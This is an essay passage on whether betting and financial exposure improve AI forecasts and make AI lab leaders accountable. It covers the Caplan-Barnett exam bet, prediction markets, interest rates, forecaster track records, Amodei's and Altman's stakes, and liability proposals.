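Bryan Caplan, who took the optimistic side of the end-of-the-world bets, has also bet as a skeptic. ChatGPT had earned a D on his labor economics midterm, and he believed that at least 95% of new technologies overpromise and underdeliver. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan (2023) therefore bet $500 against Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, which tracks AI trends. Barnett wins if an AI of his choosing gets an A on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterms by January 30, 2029. Caplan grades the exams, but Barnett can appeal to another economist.

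Three months later, GPT-4 took the midterm that ChatGPT had nearly failed. It scored 73 out of 100, an A, and would have placed fourth in the class. Caplan first suspected that his own blog post had leaked into the training data, but friends who knew the field assured him it hadn't. He wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that "base rates have clearly failed me", and that he would have expected an even mix of A's and B's only by 2029. GPT-4 also got an A on a new midterm, which it could not have seen. In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan compared himself to doubting Thomas after touching the wounds.

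Caplan still didn't concede the bet. He thought he had a 10% to 15% chance of winning by luck (Manifold's traders gave him 7% in February 2025), and inflation was eroding what he would owe. The exam results would have changed his mind without any money at stake, and the $500 gave him a reason to hold out after they had. The wager was useful because it made him say in advance what would count as success.

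After AI earned an A in economics, Caplan accepted that it could pass his exams, but he treats its effect on the economy as a separate question. He still expects that effect to take decades, as electricity's did. In a later wager, described in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, he pays $5,000 if gross world product reaches four times its 2024 level, or falls to half of it, in any year through 2044. Otherwise he receives $1,000. Separating the two questions is reasonable, but it means that winning the exam bet would do little to settle the argument deBoer wants to have.

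Barnett also lost a bet, which he and Tamay Besiroglu offered in 2022 to people who expected AGI soon. Two people accepted, and by that November Barnett thought he would probably lose. According to the updates in their *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Barnett conceded in March 2023, Besiroglu conceded in December, and both paid. Barnett apparently wrote in a comment on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* that his timelines were too long and that he hadn't noticed that past trends already suggested he would lose. Within months of his first doubts, he had bet on the other side against Caplan, which is more learning than Taleb expects of individuals. One case proves little, but advocates of betting hope for this result.

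### Does real money make forecasts better?

Much of the case for real-money markets rests on the idea that people think harder when they can lose money. Emile Servan-Schreiber, who has run play-money markets for 25 years, calls this false. In 2003, he bet the economist Justin Wolfers a bottle of wine that his play-money exchange, NewsFutures, could match TradeSports, then the largest real-money prediction market operating in the US. They compared the two over a full American football season of more than 200 games, and entered both in a contest with 1,947 individual forecasters. Servan-Schreiber (2026) reports in *Prediction markets can work without money on the line* that NewsFutures finished sixth and TradeSports eighth, and that Wolfers sent the wine.

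Servan-Schreiber's conclusion that "money did not matter at all" is too strong. The two exchanges finished two places apart in a large contest, which is close to a tie, and football has plenty of public statistics and fans who study them for free. Rosenbloom and Notz (2006) compared the same two exchanges in *Statistical Tests of Real-Money versus Play-Money Prediction Markets* and found that the real-money one was significantly more accurate on events outside sports. Money may matter more when a question is dull and somebody has to be paid to research it.

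His second piece of evidence comes from Hypermind, his current play-money market. Across four political surprises in 2016 and 2017 (the Brexit vote, Donald Trump's nomination, Trump's election and Emmanuel Macron's victory), Hypermind's probabilities were on average 16% more accurate than PredictIt's and 17% more accurate than Betfair's, both real-money markets. But four events is a small sample, and he picked them because they had shocked people. When an outsider wins, any market that was less sure of the favorite gets a better score, whether or not its traders knew more. Servan-Schreiber also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, since he runs Hypermind and co-founded a company that sells AI forecasts.

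His explanation is more useful than his statistics. In a real-money market, a rich trader can move the price without knowing anything. In a play-money market where everyone starts with the same amount, traders gain influence only by being right repeatedly, and those who are often wrong run out of points. This suggests that Taleb's filter can work without financial losses, as long as people who are often wrong lose influence.

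An analysis in Asterisk (2026) covers Kalshi and Polymarket, the two biggest real-money markets, from January 2024 to early March 2026. Its author began with about 194,000 contracts and kept 6,797 that could be useful to someone other than a gambler. Among contracts that ran for at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample, those with more trading were more accurate. The relationship was not statistically significant for shorter contracts. The author suggests that popular short contracts attract people who trade for entertainment, or that a few people placing large bets account for much of the volume.

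These results don't isolate the effect of having money at stake. Volume measures how much money changes hands, and a contract can have high volume because a few people trade carelessly with money they can afford to lose. The author also couldn't compare these exchanges with play-money sites because too few of their questions overlapped.

Real-money markets on AI are thin. The author counted a few dozen contracts with $25 million in volume, mostly on which company will have the top model on a given date. Kalshi's weekly version is too short to inform any decision, and it settles by Arena, a ranking based on users' votes that AI experts don't consider a credible measure of ability. A firm choosing a supplier or an official drafting a rule would learn almost nothing from the price. The author runs FutureSearch, a startup that sells AI forecasts and so competes with these markets, but anyone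 can check this complaint by reading the contracts. DeBoer and Alexander disagree about employment and growth over many years, and a trader betting on either would have to tie up money for just as long.

### The argument from interest rates

Bond investors already tie up money for decades, and in far larger sums. Basil Halperin, Trevor Chow and Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that bond prices therefore show whether investors expect AI to transform the world. People who expect to be much richer soon, or to die, have less reason to save, so lenders can demand more and long-term interest rates should rise. In the standard model, the real interest rate is roughly

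r = ρ + δ + η × g

where ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. Suppose ρ is 1% and η is 1. Ordinary growth of 2% with no risk of extinction gives a real rate of 3%. Growth of 10% gives 11%, and a 3% yearly chance of extinction with ordinary growth gives 6%. Long-term real rates were below 2% when the three economists wrote. They concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI, safe or unsafe, for decades.

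Anyone who disagrees can bet against long-term bonds. If the real rate on a 30-year inflation-protected bond that pays everything at maturity rises from 2% to 5%, the bond loses 58% of its value and a short seller gains that amount. The short seller gains more if the rate rises further, so the bet is much closer than a yes-or-no contract to what Taleb means by exposure. It also pays when other investors become convinced, which could be long before the event.

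The argument has two weak points. First, fear of a disaster that people expect to survive makes them save more, which lowers interest rates. A worker who expects AI to take his job while shareholders get rich has good reason to save, so people could be quite worried even when rates are low. Second, the bet is expensive to hold. One fund that makes a triple-leveraged bet against long-term US government bonds lost about 85% over ten years. A manager who is right about 2035 may lose all his clients by 2030, so even very large markets can misprice a distant event.

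In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Andrews and Farboodi tested whether news about AI moves interest rates in the predicted direction. They found that long-term US bond yields fell on average around major model releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. In the standard economic model, that means investors became less hopeful about growth or less worried about extreme outcomes. But prices respond only to the surprise in a release, so even a good model can disappoint investors if it falls short of its publicity. The result shows how investors reacted to a few announcements, but it is weak evidence of how likely they thought a transformation was beforehand.

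### Who forecast AI progress best

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace of progress, and company leaders came closest, though they were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

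The people with the most money at stake were the most accurate, which seems to fit Taleb's principle, but those with more at stake also knew more. A chief executive sees unreleased models and sales figures that a superforecaster can only guess at, and decides how much to spend on the next model. Chief executives also set their company's prices, which makes its revenue easier for them to forecast.

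Leaders also gain from optimism, and in these 18 months optimistic forecasts happened to be right. Suppose a test score will reach 90, and careful outsiders working from past trends predict 50. An executive who privately agrees with them but adds 80% to impress investors will say 90 and look prescient. Had progress stalled at 50, the same habit would have made him the worst forecaster of the group. Todd's groups don't let us separate the effect of a financial stake from that of knowledge, because that would require comparing insiders who own shares with insiders who don't, over a period that includes some disappointments.

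The superforecasters' record is also evidence against the idea that they get AI wrong because they have no stake in the outcome. They predict elections and wars better than almost everyone, with little or no money at stake there either, so something about AI makes it harder for them to predict.

AI systems now provide a cleaner test of Taleb's principle, since they have no savings or careers to lose. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares them with the best humans on a standard set of questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and came from people working largely alone, with little chance to update. The institute acknowledges that its comparison relies on an extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time.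 Live contests don't need that extrapolation. In one season of the Metaculus Cup, where humans and AIs answer about fifty questions side by side, humans took the first two places and an AI came third, as Alexander reported in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. By November 2026, AI forecasters equaled or beat top humans on traditional questions, according to Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026).

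Developers can test these systems on thousands of questions and discard the versions that do badly, so the filter works without anyone losing money. But it works only where many questions can be answered quickly. Both human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress. In September 2026, AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. That summer, top human and AI forecasters had given a 5% chance of this happening before the end of the year.

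## Lab leaders: what they gain, and what they lose if they are wrong

The heads of AI companies make forecasts, but they also decide what to build and when to release it, so their mistakes can hurt people who never relied on their predictions. Under Taleb's rule, they should bear part of that harm themselves. Two of the best-known leaders hold very different stakes, and neither stake is a good way to make them share the harm.

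### Amodei's shares

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, at $83 a share. He and the six other co-founders each sold about $280 million of shares in the offering and kept about $20 billion worth, according to *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The shares closed the first day near $97 but ended November 24 at $81.91, according to *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (Faridi, 2026). That fall cost Amodei about $3.6 billion on paper.

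Amodei would therefore lose a great deal if AI disappointed investors. But even if his shares became worthless, he would still have the $280 million, before tax, and he never had to pay $20 billion for his stake. Taleb and Sandis, writing about corporate managers, call having more to gain than to lose optionality. By their figures, US managers earned more than $400 billion between 2000 and 2010, while shareholders ended up as much as $2 trillion worse off than if they had held cash. A founder who keeps nearly all his shares is more exposed to losses than those managers were.

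Anthropic's co-founders have each pledged 80% of their shares to philanthropy. If Amodei keeps his pledge, his own stake would be about $4 billion, which weakens his motive to promote the company but also reduces what he loses if it fails. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors the pledges are voluntary and revocable. *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that about 2% of the shares listed under Amodei's name were in charitable funds as of September 30. He no longer owned those shares but still voted them.

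The voting rules are a bigger problem for Taleb's test. The co-founders own roughly a tenth of Anthropic but control 50.1% of the shareholder vote through a special share. Each has a say in how that share votes as long as he or she keeps at least 2% of the stock he or she had at the listing. Amodei could therefore part with 98% of his stock, keeping about $400 million worth, and still help control the company. A trust can appoint most of the board, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

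Amodei's personal legal exposure is mostly to investors. US securities law lets buyers of newly listed shares sue the executives who signed the offering documents if those documents were materially misleading. Someone harmed by an AI model would normally have to sue the company, and could get money from Amodei himself only by showing that he took part in the wrongdoing. Companies also commonly insure their executives against lawsuits. *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes the company's prospectus as warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Liability to investors may help explain this warning, which makes it harder for shareholders to complain later that they weren't told but does nothing for anyone else.

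### Altman's missing stake

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, owns no shares in it directly. He has only a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old investment by Y Combinator, the start-up investor he once ran. He said in an interview that turning down equity had been a mistake and destroyed trust, because most people don't think that way about money (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*).

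Altman still has things to gain. When an interviewer asked whether he did the job for power, he said that this "would be closer to true", and that he wanted interesting, impactful work and to leave a mark. He also has many other investments. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, expected OpenAI's confidential filing for a share listing to draw attention to possible conflicts of interest involving those investments. If OpenAI buys from a company that Altman partly owns, he can profit from the purchase even if OpenAI never earns the money back.

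If AI disappoints, Altman could lose his job, his standing and part of the value of those investments. If it harms people, he could lose the same things and face lawsuits. Taleb and Sandis count reputation as exposure. But lower future earnings would do little to deter a rich man who says there is no more "stuff" he wants, and public disgrace might worry him more.

Altman's handling of OpenAI's listing shows how hard it is to infer a leader's motives from his actions. In September 2026, he said that safety made it an "ill-advised moment" to go public. Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*, points out that the date had already been 2027 for months, and that earlier accounts of the delay had cited the company's valuation and readiness. All these reasons could be genuine, but each supports waiting, so we can't tell from the delay which one mattered.

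### Why a bigger stake doesn't help

Equity alone fails Taleb's test because shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. Suppose a company worth $1.1 trillion, about Anthropic's value after two days of trading, can release a model that will add $50 billion to its value if all goes well. If it goes badly, the model does $20 trillion of damage and the shares become worthless. With p as the chance of disaster and amounts in billions, shareholders gain on average if

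50 × (1 − p) > 1,100 × p

The release is worthwhile for shareholders if the risk p is below about 4.3%. For everyone together, the loss is 20,000 rather than the shareholders' 1,100, so the release is worthwhile only if p is below 0.25%. At a risk of 2%, well-informed shareholders who cared only about money would want a release that does far more harm than good.

Giving the chief executive more shares doesn't change the break-even point. Someone who owns 10% of the company has ten times as much to lose as someone who owns 1%, but also ten times as much to gain, so both break even at 4.3%. That figure would fall only if the decision-maker bore some of the harm to outsiders.

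### Conviction or conflict of interest?

Amodei sold only about 1.4% of his shares in the offering, when someone who privately thought AI was a bubble would have wanted to sell more. This is decent evidence about his commercial expectations, although underwriters usually bar insiders from selling for some months after a listing. It is not evidence that he thinks AI is safe, because someone who saw a 10% chance of extinction could still sensibly hold the shares for the 90% chance that it doesn't happen.

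Amodei's critics can point out that every dollar on the share price is worth almost $240 million to him, which gives him a reason to describe AI as both powerful and manageable. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic used its filing to play down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety so that it would sound like a normal company. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he also complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

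But Amodei also warns about AI more than he would seem to need to if he only wanted to sell it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called for slower progress and said that commercial incentives could spur a race to the bottom. He acknowledged that people accuse Anthropic of hype and of seeking regulation that suits itself. A warning is better evidence of sincerity if it costs the speaker sales, but outsiders often can't tell whether it does, because calling a product dangerously powerful may attract some customers as well as frighten others.

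Sincere conviction can also make a leader more dangerous. Taleb and Sandis discuss overconfident executives in a footnote based on work by the economists Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate. *Who Makes Acquisitions?* (2008), by Malmendier and Tate, classed executives as overconfident if they kept stock options that a cautious person would have cashed in. The odds that these executives would buy another company were 65% higher than for other executives. When they announced a purchase, their own company's shares fell by an average of 0.9%, compared with 0.12% for the others. Taleb and Sandis respond that executives who misunderstand risk are also more likely to ruin themselves. In ordinary business, that eventually removes them, but removal comes too late if the mistake that ruins an AI company is also a disaster for everyone else.

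Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, raises a different worry about powerful forecasters in The Maybe's podcast episode *Beware the AI Prophets* (2026), where she calls prediction "a command disguised as description". When an executive says that AI will do your job next year, employers who believe it buy the product and reorganize around it, which helps make the forecast come true.

Self-fulfilling predictions undermine Taleb's filter, which assumes that forecasters who are often right know something. Suppose 30% of companies would replace their call-center staff with AI on their own judgment, but 50% do so after hearing confident predictions. An executive who predicted 50% turns out to be right and has higher sales, while an analyst who judged the technology correctly and predicted 30% looks foolish. Véliz grants that some predictions, such as a rain forecast from a reliable app, are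 useful educated guesses. Her argument is strongest for hiring and investment, where belief directly changes the outcome, and weaker for technical questions such as whether a model can prove a given theorem.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the risk of disaster depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI, including lab leaders, and is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll. If he is right, a leader's forecast that AI will go well is partly a promise about the leader's own conduct, like a builder's assurance that a house is safe. Exposing the leader to losses if the forecast is wrong would then be more useful than exposing a pundit, because it could push the leader to keep the promise.

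### "They would die too"

Some people argue that lab leaders already have as much skin in the game as possible, because an AI that killed everyone would kill them and their families. This is partly right, since a leader who privately expected his next model to cause extinction would have to be suicidal to release it. Pure cynicism is therefore unlikely to explain what the companies are doing.

But leaders share the downside equally with everyone else while receiving far more of the upside. Suppose two people each value the rest of their lives at 100. One runs an AI company and would gain 10 in wealth and fame by moving fast. The other is a customer who would gain 0.5 from cheaper services. If they can enjoy these gains only by surviving, the leader breaks even at a 9% chance of extinction and the customer at 0.5%. Even a leader who is afraid to die would therefore accept about 18 times as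 much risk as the customer would. This calculation leaves out any value they place on other people's lives.

Competition weakens the deterrent further. If a leader thinks the risk of extinction is 12% when every company races and 11% if his own company stops, stopping means giving up nearly all his gains to reduce the risk by one percentage point. Amodei makes a version of this argument when he says that not building AI may place it in the hands of authoritarian powers. Fear of death also doesn't deter anyone who believes the danger is small. And it gives leaders no reason to prevent disasters they would probably survive, such as a cyberattack on hospitals or mass unemployment. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher resigned, saying that the labs were gambling with people's lives.

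Taleb and Sandis don't consider shared ruin a sufficient safeguard. They write that their rule is "far more rigid" for systemic risks, and that a certain class of people should never make some decisions. Where decision-makers can't be made to share the harm from their errors, Taleb and Sandis would change the system so that errors do less damage. Applied to AI, this would favor outside limits on what any company may build, rather than better incentives for the people in charge. But they don't say who belongs to that class, and someone would have to set the limits, perhaps a government official who might lose even less than Amodei by getting them wrong.

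### What restraint has cost so far

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, risked a much larger share of his wealth than either chief executive appears to have done. OpenAI's exit papers asked him to promise not to criticize the company, and he refused even though he stood to lose his vested shares. *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance* (Roose, 2024) reports that the shares were worth about $1.7 million, and Kokotajlo put them at about 85% of his family's net worth. After Vox reported on the agreements in May 2024, OpenAI dropped the condition, and he kept the shares.

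Kokotajlo didn't know that when he refused, so his decision is strong evidence of sincerity. But it isn't skin in the game in Taleb's sense, because he would have lost the money whether he was right or wrong about OpenAI. Altman's decision to take no equity may have cost him billions, but it isn't skin in the game either, because it shows what he cares about without penalizing him for being wrong. Kokotajlo now mainly risks his reputation, since he runs the AI Futures Project, which publishes dated forecasts that anyone can check.

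Anthropic's most visible act of restraint has been to delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of building its next model. Amodei announced on November 30, 2026, that the company had delayed it by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling this "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction, but not far enough. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than six weeks, and probably an international agreement.

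Even a step that falls far short of what is needed can hurt the company that takes it. Anthropic also moved a significant number of researchers from improving its models to safety work, according to a commenter on StanislavKrym's post. The company went further than it had seemed willing to a month earlier, when Mowshowitz took its filing to mean that it would slow down only if the whole industry did.

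Investors don't seem to have minded the announcement. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares were up about 8%, to $98.85, in early trading that day. On paper, Amodei gained about $1.7 billion that morning. The rise may have had other causes, and Anthropic could still lose customers because of the delay, but so far there is no sign that Amodei has lost anything by it.

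### Making developers pay

Lawmakers could impose the exposure that leaders lack. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Under ordinary negligence law, a victim must show that the developer was careless, which is hard when even the developer can't explain what the model did. Liability also puts the cost of harm on the people who know most about the danger, as Hammurabi's rule did. Regulators don't have to know in advance which precautions will work.

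Liability works best for damage that the company can afford. If the same $1.1 trillion company stood to gain $50 billion but could cause $200 billion in damage, and nobody could make it pay, its shareholders might want to release the model at almost any level of risk. If it had to pay in full, they would want to release it only when the chance of damage was below 20%, which is also the break-even point for everyone together. But if the damage were $20 trillion, the company would go bankrupt long before it had paid in full, and its shareholders would still break even at a 4.3% chance of damage. A start-up with few assets has even less to lose, so liability could push risky work toward the companies least able to pay for the damage.

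In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2024) suggests that courts award extra damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse, so that a company pays for the risk of a disaster that would bankrupt it. If such near misses are 100 times as common as a $20 trillion disaster, a penalty of $200 billion for each one would make the company's expected payments match the expected harm, and a company worth $1.1 trillion could pay it. But a court would have to estimate how much rarer the disaster is, and Taleb thinks nobody can know that kind of number. Some disasters may also come without a near miss.

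No payment can compensate the dead, and after extinction no court would exist to order one. Liability can also make developers too cautious, because they pay for all the harm but collect only part of the benefit. Suppose the model in the $20 trillion example would also bring its users $200 billion in benefits that the company can't charge for. Society as a whole would then gain, on average, from its release at any risk below 1.2%. But a company that somehow had to pay for the full damage would withhold the model at any risk above 0.25%, and patients might wait longer for treatments it could have helped to find.

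The fines in New York's RAISE Act are too small to raise this worry. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the threshold. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, by Mowshowitz's account, which is about $1 million every eight minutes.

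Under the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive of a listed company must certify its financial reports, and one who willfully certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 20 years. A similar rule for AI safety reports would expose lab leaders to prison whatever their shares were worth, and prosecutors could use it before a model had hurt anyone. It would deter a leader from hiding a known danger, but it wouldn't stop one who believed a dangerous model was safe.
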